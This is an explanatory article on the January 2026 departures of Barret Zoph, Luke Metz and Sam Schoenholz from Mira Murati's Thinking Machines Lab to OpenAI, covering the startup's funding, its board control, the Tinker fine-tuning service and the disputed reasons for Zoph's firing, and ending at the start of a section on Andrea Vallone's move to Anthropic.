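# The January 2026 departures from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI

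## Thinking Machines Lab before January 2026

On 14 January 2026, the San Francisco startup Thinking Machines Lab fired its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Within an hour, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had hired Zoph and two of his colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz.

All three were returning to OpenAI. Thinking Machines was less than a year old, and many of its first employees had come from OpenAI, including its chief executive, Mira Murati. She joined OpenAI in 2018 and was its chief technology officer from May 2022 to September 2024, overseeing the development of ChatGPT in that role. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and replaced him with Murati for three days. Altman got his job back soon afterwards. According to *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* (Rumage, 2026), Murati and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist,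 had both taken concerns about Altman to the board, then signed the petition calling for the board to resign and Altman to return. Murati left about ten months later, saying she wanted to explore other opportunities.

Her new company introduced itself in February 2025 with about 30 employees. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The founding blog post complained that knowledge of how advanced AI systems are trained sits inside a few top laboratories, and it promised published research and systems that people could adapt to their own field. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) picked out another line from the post, on building "multimodal systems that work with people collaboratively" instead of concentrating only on fully autonomous ones. (A multimodal system handles images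 or sound as well as text.)

Journalists use the word "neolab" for a young, heavily funded company that sets out to do frontier AI research, meaning research at the level of the most capable models, before it has large products or revenue. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) lists Thinking Machines in this group alongside Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever started after he too left OpenAI and for which he raised $1 billion in late 2024.

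### The six co-founders

Thinking Machines had six co-founders, all of whom had worked at OpenAI. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that invested in the company, lists their titles on its page *Thinking Machines*.

| Co-founder | Executive title | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief executive | Chief technology officer of OpenAI |
| John Schulman | Chief scientist | Co-founder of OpenAI, then five months at Anthropic |
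| Barret Zoph | Chief technology officer | Vice president of research at OpenAI |
| Lilian Weng | None | Vice president at OpenAI |
| Andrew Tulloch | None | Meta and OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | None | Research scientist at OpenAI |

Zoph worked at OpenAI on post-training, the stages after a model's main training that shape how it answers and behaves. He and Murati both left in September 2024. Schulman had left a month earlier for Anthropic, the rival laboratory that makes the Claude models. Fortune (2025) counted at least seven former OpenAI employees among the 29 people Thinking Machines Lab named as staff at its launch, and other counts were as high as 20.

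Of the three people who returned to OpenAI in January 2026, only Zoph held an executive title. Metz was a co-founder without one. Schoenholz was not a co-founder, but Kahn and Goldman describe him as a member of the "founding team", the wider group of early researchers and engineers. Some headlines referred to all three as executives, while Bloomberg used the safer word "staffers" in *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

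### The seed round

In July 2025 the company confirmed that it had raised $2 billion in a seed round, a startup's first large sale of shares, which valued the whole company at $12 billion. *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible* (Hinchliffe, 2025) calls it the largest seed round in the history of venture capital. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. The other investors included Nvidia and AMD, which design the chips that AI companies train on, as well as Accel, ServiceNow, Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street. The government of Albania, where Murati was born, invested $10 million.

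According to Hinchliffe, the round was so large because Thinking Machines was starting years behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had to buy computing power and hire researchers to compete with them. At the time, almost nobody outside the company knew what it was building.

Reports of the round give two valuations, $10 billion and $12 billion, which differ by the $2 billion invested. In June, Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gave the lower figure as the value "before the investment", or pre-money. Adding the $2 billion gives a post-money valuation of $12 billion. On those terms, the new investors own about 17 per cent of the company; if $10 billion had been the post-money figure, they would own 20 per cent.

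Not every outlet distinguished between the two figures. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) described $10 billion as an earlier valuation that had since "shot up", although Bloomberg's wording suggests that the valuation had not changed. Five months later, SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) again gave the valuation as $10 billion, without the qualification.

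While the deal was still under negotiation, Don Butler, a managing director at Thomvest Ventures, explained in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) why investors would pay this much for a company with no product. If the startup failed, he reasoned, a company such as Microsoft would probably still pay one or two billion dollars to acquire the team. Startup investors usually hold a liquidation preference, a right to recover their money from a sale before other shareholders get anything, so a sale at about the sum raised would repay them. Beyond that, they were betting that the company would become the next Google or Meta. This is a reasonable way to justify the price, but the protection against loss depends on the staff, who can resign.

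### Who decides

The terms of the round also gave Murati unusual control. In spring 2025, Stephanie Palazzolo and Natasha Mascarenhas of The Information reported that, according to documents potential investors had received, Murati's vote on the board would count for as much as all the other directors' votes combined, plus one, so she could outvote them even if they all opposed her.

In a later column for The Information, Palazzolo described this as effectively a full veto over decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer, firing executives and approving their pay. If anything, "veto" understates the power, because a guaranteed majority also lets its holder push through a decision that everyone else opposes.

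According to Garfinkle, the founding team's shares were also to carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. If the team held 30 of every 100 shares, it would have 3,000 votes to the other shareholders' 70. The others would then have about 2 per cent of the vote while owning 70 per cent of the company. The founding team would keep its voting majority even if its holding shrank to just over 1 per cent of the shares.

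A co-founder who disagrees with Murati cannot outvote her, even with the support of every other director. Suppose the board consisted of Murati, two other co-founders and two investors, and one of those co-founders wanted to put most of the year's computing budget into a large model of the company's own. If Murati opposed the proposal and the other three directors supported it, it would pass four to one on a board where each director had one vote. Because Murati would have five votes on this board, it would fail five to four.

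The co-founder could appeal to the shareholders, but the investors' shares carry little weight in a shareholder vote, so the co-founder would need support from the other members of the founding team. Even if they all agreed and elected friendlier directors, those directors would face the same weighted vote on the board. The co-founder can therefore keep trying to persuade Murati, accept the decision, or leave. If Murati decides the co-founder should go, the same five votes are enough to remove them.

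Investors disagreed about whether such terms made sense. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, who had seen a similar clause in another deal that month, called it "a governance innovation" and told Garfinkle that it keeps founders from losing control of their company as investors gain board seats with each funding round. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a board exists to check major decisions, and that if the founder wins every vote, the other directors have no real say in decisions such as whether to sell the company. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings thought that such clauses sometimes only put in writing the control a founder already has.

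Stevens has a point about the daily running of a startup, but the clause matters in a crisis. Murati had lived through one in 2023, when OpenAI's directors used their majority to dismiss Altman. Under the reported terms, no majority of Thinking Machines' directors could dismiss her.

The details come from documents that predate the closing of the round, and the company declined to comment on them to Garfinkle. Rumage, writing in the week before the January departures, describes Murati's power to outvote the rest of the board as a settled fact. Murati could lose this power, since Garfinkle notes that investors in later rounds tend to ask for more conventional terms if a company's results are mediocre.

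### Tinker

The company launched its first product, Tinker, on 1 October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further so that it does a particular task better. A hospital group might want a model that recognises the patterns of rare diseases, and a law firm might want one trained on the regulations of a single industry. Customers start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They write the training procedure, and Thinking Machines supplies the computers to run it.

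The customer begins by naming a base model in a line of Python code. The script can run on an ordinary computer without the specialised chips that training requires. It contains the customer's data and a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from what the customer wants. Thinking Machines' documentation, *Tinker*, describes a handful of commands that the script sends to the company's servers. The forward_backward command runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates how each adjustable number in it should change to lower the loss. The optim_step command makes those changes. The sample command gets answers from the partly trained model, either to test it or, in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), to score the answers and feed the scores back into training. The customer can repeat these steps as often as they like, then download the trained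 weights and run them elsewhere.

Everything else happens on the company's clusters. Thinking Machines listed scheduling, resource allocation and recovery from hardware failures in its launch post. These jobs are dull, and they are hard when a model is so large that it has to be spread over many chips.

Tinker lets the customer choose the training algorithm, whereas in a more conventional fine-tuning service the customer uploads a dataset and the provider picks the algorithm. This is why Tinker appealed to researchers first. Groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley had early access, and the Princeton group used it to train models that prove mathematical theorems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was another early user. Its *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* predicted that reinforcement learning experiments on big models would become substantially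 easier. It also described a security benefit, because a design like this allows many kinds of research without direct access to the model.

Tinker keeps its costs down with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which other researchers introduced in 2021. A layer of a language model is essentially a large table of numbers, W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin tables, B (4,096 rows by, say, 16 columns) and A (16 rows by 4,096 columns). Their product, BA, has the same shape as W, and the tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1 per cent as many as W. Because the base model stays fixed, many customers' training runs can share one pool of chips.

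Rumage reports that the company's own study found LoRA, when configured correctly, could rival full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. That covers much of what customers want, but the saving does not extend to building a new model.

A laboratory that trains its own model starts from random numbers and an enormous body of text, and pays for long runs on very large numbers of chips before the model can do anything useful. Tinker's customers skip that stage by starting from open-weight models that other companies have already paid to train. In late 2025 the models in the Tinker catalogue came from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Thinking Machines was selling its skill at running training jobs on its competitors' models.

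### Late 2025

Murati had been wary of the attention before Tinker came out. In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to recruit several of her researchers, and at first they all declined. Two people who saw her message to staff told The Information that she shared a flattering article about it but told them not to gloat, since the company had not yet built a product.

On December 12, 2025, the company opened Tinker, its first product, to everyone after a private test. It had also published research, including a study of how to make a language model's answers more consistent from one run to the next. The staff had grown to about 100. Tulloch had left for Meta in October, the first co-founder to go, according to Contrary Research. A month later, Soumith Chintala left Meta to join the company. He is a co-creator of PyTorch, the open-source software framework on which much of AI research runs. The company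 was in talks to raise more money at a valuation of $50 billion.

It still had no model of its own. Schulman said on a podcast that the first ones would come in 2026.

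## Barret Zoph: the firing and the disputed reasons

According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, Barret Zoph said he contacted Sam Altman about returning to OpenAI as early as October 2025, three months before Murati fired him. That October, Andrew Tulloch had just left for Meta, and Thinking Machines was about to begin talks with investors at a $50 billion valuation.

The two companies' accounts agree on the main events that followed but differ on why Murati fired Zoph. It is unclear how much she knew of his plans when she fired him.

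### Before the meeting

By January, Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz had held talks with both OpenAI and Meta about joining as a group, according to Contrary Research. Fidji Simo, who leads OpenAI's product work as CEO of Applications, later wrote that the hires had been "in the works for several weeks". That suggests less than three months, but a first approach in October and serious negotiations from about December would fit both statements.

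The journalist Alex Heath reported in *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, published in his newsletter Sources, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached Murati in 2025 about buying Thinking Machines. People Heath spoke to said the talks did not get far. Contrary Research also mentions failed acquisition talks that year and counts them among the disagreements over direction that preceded the January departures.

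Heath does not say whether any co-founders favoured a sale. Murati's reported majority on the board would have let her refuse an offer in any case.

Zoph took a break in 2025 and returned in July as a technical contributor with fewer responsibilities, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*. Unnamed executives at Thinking Machines complained that his performance dropped after he came back, Contrary Research reports.

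Zoph told the Journal that managers commonly return to individual contributor work, meaning research or engineering without managing a team. He said he did this for two months and worked on several projects. He also said he took time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family. He was still chief technology officer in January.

### Monday 12 January

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz met Murati at the start of the week. They told her they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that she give Zoph the final say over technical decisions, according to Contrary Research. Murati responded by asking why Zoph had not been doing his job in recent months, the Journal's sources said.

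The Journal places this meeting two days before the firing. Simo wrote that, on the Monday, Zoph told Murati he was considering leaving. Both probably describe the same conversation, although Zoph could have raised his departure with her separately that day.

A chief technology officer would normally already have considerable authority over technical decisions. Zoph's request for it implies that he had lost it when his role shrank, or that Murati had never given him the last word. Granting the request would also have let him largely decide what kind of company it was, since its technical decisions included whether to train a large model of its own and how to divide its chips between that work and Tinker's customers.

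Heath's sources said that the startup lacked a clear product or business strategy, and he noted that it had not been training a foundation model, the type of large general-purpose model that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that people had been frustrated by the lack of clarity about products, but that the company had more recently resolved these issues. If so, it is harder to explain the timing of the meeting by strategy alone.

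Murati had little reason to agree, because she was unhappy with Zoph's recent work and he was asking for more control over everyone else's work. The board could not overrule her, and the three had already spent weeks preparing to leave.

### Wednesday 14 January

Two days later, Murati called an all-staff meeting. She announced that she had fired Zoph for poor performance and for speaking with competitors, a person familiar with the matter told Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information. During the meeting, Metz and Schoenholz each posted in the company's Slack that they were quitting.

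Murati announced publicly on X at 4:13 pm, "We have parted ways with Barret Zoph," but gave no reason. The rest of the post introduced Soumith Chintala as the new chief technology officer and praised him as "a brilliant and seasoned leader". Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026) reproduces the text.

Chintala had worked at Thinking Machines for only about two months, but he was a natural choice. His work on PyTorch suited a company whose business was then running training jobs. Zoph specialised in post-training, which matters most to a company with its own model to refine.

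At 5:11 pm, 58 minutes after Murati's post, Simo announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. Zoph would report to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph. Contrary Research gives both times without a time zone, but they must be Pacific time, because Bloomberg published its story on the hires at 5:32 pm in San Francisco.

OpenAI had been negotiating for weeks before the episode became public, so the recruitment was slower than the 58 minutes made it look. By then, Simo knew who would report to whom and Murati had a successor ready to name, though Murati may have had as little as two days to prepare.

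Simo also sent a memo to OpenAI's staff that day. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was "considering leaving", and that Murati "fired him today". She acknowledged that staff might have seen claims that Murati fired him for "unethical reasons", but wrote, "We do not share these concerns." Kahn and Goldman quote the memo from Bloomberg's reporting, and Heath saw it himself, so there is little doubt about the wording.

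### What Murati told her staff

Murati's reasons became public through anonymous sources, whose accounts differed. Woo and Palazzolo's source mentioned poor performance and speaking with competitors. In a separate newsletter for The Information, Palazzolo cited a person with knowledge of the situation who said Murati had told staff she fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". The Journal reported an internal statement about problems with his performance and conduct.

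The journalist Kylie Robison also attributed the phrase "unethical conduct" to two sources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines*, and Kahn and Goldman credit it to the technology publication Core Memory. These reports may not be independent, because about 100 people worked at Thinking Machines and the same few may have spoken to several reporters. Even if every source was different, they would mostly be confirming what Murati said at work that day, not that Zoph had done anything wrong.

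It is also unclear what "conduct" meant. It might have meant only talking to competitors, with one listener repeating Murati's complaint and another summarising it as unethical. The Independent reports that the Journal's sources linked her concerns to a relationship between Zoph and a junior colleague who did not report to him. They said Murati had known about the relationship since the previous summer, so it cannot by itself explain a firing in January.

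The most serious allegation came from a single anonymous source, who told WIRED that Zoph had passed confidential company information to competitors. The Decoder clearly attributed the claim to one person. Heath's summary the next day said that WIRED had reported misconduct by Zoph, including the sharing of confidential information, but did not mention how many people had made the claim. His readers could easily have taken it for an established finding.

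Nobody has publicly substantiated this claim. The Decoder said OpenAI would be the obvious candidate for the recipient, but that is a guess based on where Zoph went next, and he had also been talking to Meta.

Speaking with competitors is a very different accusation from giving them secrets. Zoph could have told Altman that he wanted to come back, discussed his pay and said that two colleagues might join him, all without describing anything Thinking Machines was building. Sending OpenAI the company's training code or its plans for an unreleased model would have been a far more serious breach. There is good evidence that Zoph discussed a job, including his own account of contacting Altman, but the only evidence that he leaked secrets is the word of one unnamed person.

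Murati had reasons to describe the departure as a dismissal for cause. Thinking Machines was seeking more than $4 billion from investors, according to Benzinga's *Barret Zoph reportedly fired from Thinking Machines by Mira Murati*, and Heath's sources said the fundraising had been a struggle for a couple of months. A chief executive is in a better position with investors if she has removed a poor performer than if her chief technology officer prefers a competitor. Murati also had to face Zoph's remaining colleagues, some of whom might be tempted to follow him. These motives don't make her complaints about his work untrue, and she had reportedly raised them with him on the Monday, before she had a departure to explain.

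### How OpenAI and Zoph responded

Simo's memo is weak evidence about Zoph's behaviour. OpenAI had just hired him, and if he had passed on secrets, it might have received them. The passages that reporters quoted mention no investigation. "We do not share these concerns" could mean that OpenAI had looked into the allegation and found nothing, or that it did not think the matter serious enough to prevent the hire.

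The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman suggested that Simo saw an opportunity to damage Murati's fundraising by hiring well-known members of her team. This is one person's speculation. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to hire the three, since they were experienced researchers who had worked there before, and by Zoph's account he made the first approach.

Zoph did not comment publicly at first. When the Journal published its account the following week, he told the paper that Thinking Machines fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". He said the company had never cited to him "any performance reasons or any unethical conduct on my part" as the reason for firing him. He called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory".

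| Claim | Who made it | On the record? | Interest of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph approached Altman in October 2025 | Zoph, according to Contrary Research | Attributed to him by name | It does not help him, since it confirms early contact with a competitor |
| Murati fired him for poor performance and speaking with competitors | Murati to her staff, according to one person who spoke to The Information | No | Reassuring staff and investors |
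| He passed confidential information to competitors | One source speaking to WIRED | No | Unknown |
| OpenAI had been arranging the hires for several weeks | Simo on X | Yes | Presenting the hires as planned, and not as the rescue of a dismissed executive |
| He told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving | Simo in a staff memo | In her name, but leaked | Defending a new employee and OpenAI |
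| The company fired him only after learning that he was leaving | Zoph to the Journal | Yes | Defending his reputation |

### Where the accounts conflict

These accounts are largely compatible. Zoph was planning to leave, and Murati fired him before he did. She may have been dissatisfied with his work for months while he was unhappy with her decisions. Simo's claim that OpenAI had been arranging the hires for weeks is also consistent with Murati's claim that she dismissed him, since she could have done so while OpenAI was arranging them.

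Zoph's quoted denial is narrower than the press paraphrase of it. The Independent paraphrases him as telling the Journal that the company never cited performance issues to him, which would contradict the reports that Murati complained about his productivity on the Monday. In the statement it quotes, he denies only that the company cited performance or unethical conduct as the reason for his termination. Murati could have criticised his work on Monday, dismissed him on Wednesday without giving that reason, and then given it to the staff. All three reports would then be accurate.

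Read literally, the statement also covers only what the company told Zoph, not whether he shared confidential information. This should not count against him, since an anonymous allegation without details is hard to rebut and the burden of proof lies with whoever makes it.

The main dispute is over Murati's motive. Zoph had returned to a smaller role in July, and other executives reportedly thought his work had declined, which supports her version. But she kept him as chief technology officer for another six months and dismissed him two days after he raised the possibility of leaving. Several investors also told Palazzolo that evening that the announcement had completely surprised them, which would be a little odd if Murati had been planning for some time to remove her most senior technical executive.

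The timing supports Zoph's account of what set off the firing. Murati may well have wanted a better chief technology officer since the summer, but his plan to leave is the obvious reason for her to act that week. The two explanations also largely describe the same fact. Woo and Palazzolo's source said that she fired him partly for "speaking with competitors", and Zoph says that she fired him because she learned he was leaving. Murati saw this as disloyalty by an executive who still had access to the company's plans, while Zoph saw it as a decision to change jobs that she then punished.

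It is unclear what Murati knew by Wednesday. Simo wrote that Zoph was "considering leaving", while Zoph said the company had learned that he "would be leaving", which describes a decision rather than a possibility. Neither phrase establishes that Murati knew OpenAI was ready to hire him, or that Metz and Schoenholz were part of the arrangement.

If The Information's source is right, Murati knew by the time of the staff meeting that Zoph had been in contact with competitors. She might have heard this from Zoph on Monday, or from someone else over the next two days. If he told her only that he was thinking about leaving, and she then discovered that OpenAI had been negotiating with three of her researchers for weeks, she could reasonably have felt misled, and "unethical" would be a natural word for his conduct. If he instead told her everything on Monday, she would have had no grievance about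 his honesty, and firing him on Wednesday would have been mainly a way to announce the departure before OpenAI did. The public evidence doesn't show which version is correct.

### Since January

By early December 2026, no lawsuit over the firing had come to light, including any defamation claim by Zoph, and neither company had published findings about his conduct. A board can sometimes review a disputed dismissal independently of the chief executive who ordered it, but Murati's reported majority vote at Thinking Machines would let her block such a review.

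Emily Chang interviewed Murati for 28 minutes at Bloomberg's technology conference in San Francisco on 4 June 2026 (*Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*, 2026). It was Murati's first major public appearance in 18 months. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) leads with her preview of a new kind of model, her reflections on Altman's dismissal in 2023 and her argument that the AI industry has too few structural checks. Her reasons for firing Zoph are not among these lead topics, and the interview did not end the dispute.

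In August 2026 Google announced that Zoph would join as a vice-president of research, and a spokesman welcomed his experience in reinforcement learning and post-training. The Chinese report of the move, 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), attributes his exit from Thinking Machines to a disagreement with Murati and does not repeat the allegation about confidential information. Google hired him after seven months of press coverage, so it evidently did not regard the allegation as disqualifying, but companies rarely disclose what they check or find.

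## Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz and the researchers who followed

Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz resigned in the company's Slack during the all-staff meeting about Zoph's firing, as The Information reported. The meeting took place on Wednesday 14 January, though some accounts date it to the 19th.

The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, a summary of The Information's reporting, adds that Murati was caught off guard. She had met both men with Zoph on the Monday, so she knew they were unhappy, but she may not have known that OpenAI was hiring them as a group. That would fit her post on X that afternoon, which announced only Zoph's departure. But the detail is second-hand, and Palazzolo used almost the same phrase about the company's investors, so The Decoder may have wrongly applied it to Murati.

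### What they had worked on

Metz, Schoenholz and Zoph had all worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, before they joined OpenAI. Metz's best-known early paper, from 2015, introduced DCGAN, a neural network that learns to generate images by training against a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. One of his two co-authors was Soumith Chintala, whom Murati named chief technology officer on the day Metz resigned.

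At Google, Metz worked on learned optimisers. An optimiser is the rule for how far to adjust each number in a model at each step of training, and Tinker's optim_step command makes these adjustments. Researchers usually write the rule by hand, but Metz trained neural networks to calculate the adjustments instead. At OpenAI he helped develop an early form of ChatGPT, according to 观点新媒体's *Meta吸纳OpenAI前研究员卢克·梅茨加入超级智能实验室* (2026).

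Schoenholz trained as a physicist. At Google he studied how signals travel through very deep neural networks before training starts. If each layer weakens a signal by 10 per cent, less than 0.003 per cent of it is left after 100 layers, and the network can hardly learn. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the network's starting weights carefully. He also co-wrote JAX MD, a software library for simulating how atoms and molecules move.

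This kind of knowledge is most useful to a company that trains its own models, and Thinking Machines planned to release its first in 2026. Tinker, which it was already selling, depended more on engineers who could keep many customers' jobs running on shared chips. The two resignations therefore probably hurt the company's plans for its own models more than they hurt Tinker.

### How many followed

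In the 15 January issue of Sources, Alex Heath reported that at least a couple more people had resigned after the meeting and that others were in talks to join OpenAI. He added that the talks were fluid and that it was unclear how many people would leave. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague’s Startup* repeated the report of further talks but left out this caveat.

By Thursday, reporters had two more names. Kahn and Goldman reported that Lia Guy was going to OpenAI and that Ian O'Connell was also leaving, but they did not say where he was going. The Decoder counted five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI. Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Guy make four, so O'Connell had apparently gone elsewhere or had not said where he was going.

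The "couple" in Heath's report were probably Guy and O'Connell. Adding two to the five named people gives seven, but this probably counts Guy and O'Connell twice.

| Date (2026) | Person | Role at Thinking Machines | Destination | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Barret Zoph | Co-founder, chief technology officer | OpenAI | Announced by OpenAI | Bloomberg |
| 14 January | Luke Metz | Co-founder | OpenAI | Announced by OpenAI | Bloomberg |
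| 14 January | Sam Schoenholz | Founding team | OpenAI | Announced by OpenAI | Bloomberg |
| 15 January | Lia Guy | Researcher | OpenAI | Press reports | Kahn and Goldman |
| 15 January | Ian O'Connell | Researcher | Not given | Press reports | Kahn and Goldman |
| 15 January | Unnamed staff | Not given | OpenAI | In talks only | Sources |

The five people who left made up about 5 per cent of a staff of about 100, and the four who went to OpenAI about 4 per cent. These are minimum figures, because Kahn and Goldman wrote that "at least" two more were leaving.

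The loss was much heavier among the co-founders. Tulloch had already gone to Meta, leaving five of the original six at the start of January, and two of those five went to OpenAI on the same day.

Heath compared the week to November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. Both episodes involved a sudden dismissal at a company that depended on a few researchers, but about 95% of Thinking Machines' staff were still there at the end of the week, based on the departures reporters could count. OpenAI's staff were also trying to get their chief executive back, while Thinking Machines' staff had little reason to demand the return of Zoph, who had a new job within the hour.

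虎嗅网's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026) reports that 13 of 42 founding members (31 per cent) had left by the end of July. If the 42 include the co-founders, then Tulloch, Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Lilian Weng are five of the 13, and at most eight other founding members could have followed the January group to OpenAI by then.

Probably fewer than eight of the founding team moved to OpenAI. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* describes a "systematic raid" by Meta on the same team, so some of the eight presumably went there. The count leaves out anyone who joined Thinking Machines later and then moved to OpenAI.

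### Who was a co-founder, and who stayed

Some reports wrongly called Schoenholz a co-founder, perhaps because OpenAI announced him alongside two co-founders. *Mira Murati’s startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders* gives the correct number in its headline and describes Schoenholz only as a former OpenAI staffer who had gone to work for Murati.

Co-founders John Schulman and Weng were both still with Murati after January, and calling Schulman the only one left is another common mistake. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Weng announced her departure in the last week of July. That left Murati and Schulman as the last two co-founders.

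### Working for Simo

Simo announced reporting lines that put all three in the part of OpenAI that builds and sells products. Kahn and Goldman noted that none of the three would report to Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, and suggested the men might want to do more product work and applied research than they could at Thinking Machines.

OpenAI soon made Zoph head of enterprise AI sales, in charge of its push to sell to businesses, according to Field (2026) in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*. The company had promised to give up "side quests" and concentrate on its main sources of revenue, including enterprise and coding, before a planned stock market listing.

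Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026) describes the job more narrowly, as selling OpenAI's Codex coding tools to businesses. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce news site, is not an especially strong source on OpenAI's internal organisation, but the two descriptions are compatible because Codex could have been the main product he was selling.

Running sales, which involves contracts, prices and revenue targets, was an unusual assignment for Zoph, who had spent most of his career on research. It still made some sense, because a specialist in post-training knows what it takes to adapt a model to a customer's needs and can tell the customer when a request is unrealistic.

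The reports of the enterprise assignment concern only Zoph, and there is no similar description of what Metz and Schoenholz did. They worked under him at first, so they may have worked on products for businesses, but he could also have managed a small research group alongside the sales work.

### After OpenAI

Zoph left OpenAI in June 2026, five months after returning. He posted a goodbye message in the company's Slack, and OpenAI confirmed his departure to Field. Neither he nor OpenAI gave Field a reason.

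Other senior people left OpenAI besides Zoph. The Next Web mentions that the company lost a product chief, the head of its Sora video model and an enterprise chief technology officer on a single day in 2026. Zoph had also worked on the enterprise business, so its leadership changed a good deal within the year.

Zoph announced his next job, at Google DeepMind, in August. Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat (2026), in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, write that he had served as vice president of research at OpenAI, which could suggest that he held that post in 2026. The Next Web places it in his first period there, before he left with Murati in 2024.

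Google needed senior researchers at the time. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind most language models, announced he was leaving for OpenAI. Two days later, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported both moves alongside Zoph's exit from OpenAI. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stepped aside in August, about three weeks before Zoph's announcement.

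According to Shopifreaks, Zoph's work there will include post-training for the Gemini models. This makes Kahn and Goldman's suggestion about product work less convincing in his case, since he left a prominent commercial job at OpenAI after five months for a research post in his old speciality. He may have wanted product work in January and changed his mind once he was doing it, or accepted the commercial job because it came with OpenAI's offer.

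Metz left OpenAI the same summer. He joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs in the week of 24 August, a little over seven months after his return, and reports to Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) confirms the move through a source familiar with it but does not describe his new assignment, so it is harder to tell whether he was also moving away from product work.

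By the end of August, OpenAI had lost two of its three announced hires, including the one who initially managed the other two. Schoenholz appears to be the only one still there, as no departure had been reported by early December 2026. His current role and manager are not public.

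## Andrea Vallone: from OpenAI to Anthropic

On 15 January 2026, the day after Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, The Verge reported that Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher, had left OpenAI for Anthropic. Vallone had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users who show signs of mental distress, according to a repost of the article, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*.

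Her exit had been public for about two months. In November 2025, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* cited a WIRED report that she would leave at the end of the year. OpenAI had at first told only its staff, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese version of a Business Insider list of departed safety leaders. Vallone did not criticise the company in public. In a LinkedIn post around that time, she wrote that she had spent the past year on "a question with almost no established precedents".

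Vallone worked at OpenAI for three years. She founded its model policy team and contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. At Anthropic she reports to Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team until he resigned in May 2024. That team studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Vallone now works on alignment and fine-tuning to shape how Claude behaves in contexts new to it. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the team's work as developing training methods and data, testing models, and working out the ideal "persona" for Claude. The persona work is close to what she did at OpenAI.

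Her reasons for leaving are less clear. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment, according to an extract titled *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. "Impossible" could mean that OpenAI denied her what she needed, or only that the problem is very hard, as her LinkedIn post also suggests.

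The same Financial Times report described resources at OpenAI as tight. But according to The American Bazaar, the staff who complained that their requests were refused did not work on large language models, while Vallone's team worked on the behaviour of OpenAI's main product. The shortage better fits the case of Jerry Tworek, who was a vice-president of research. According to people close to him, OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for computing power and staff.

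### How ChatGPT should answer people in distress

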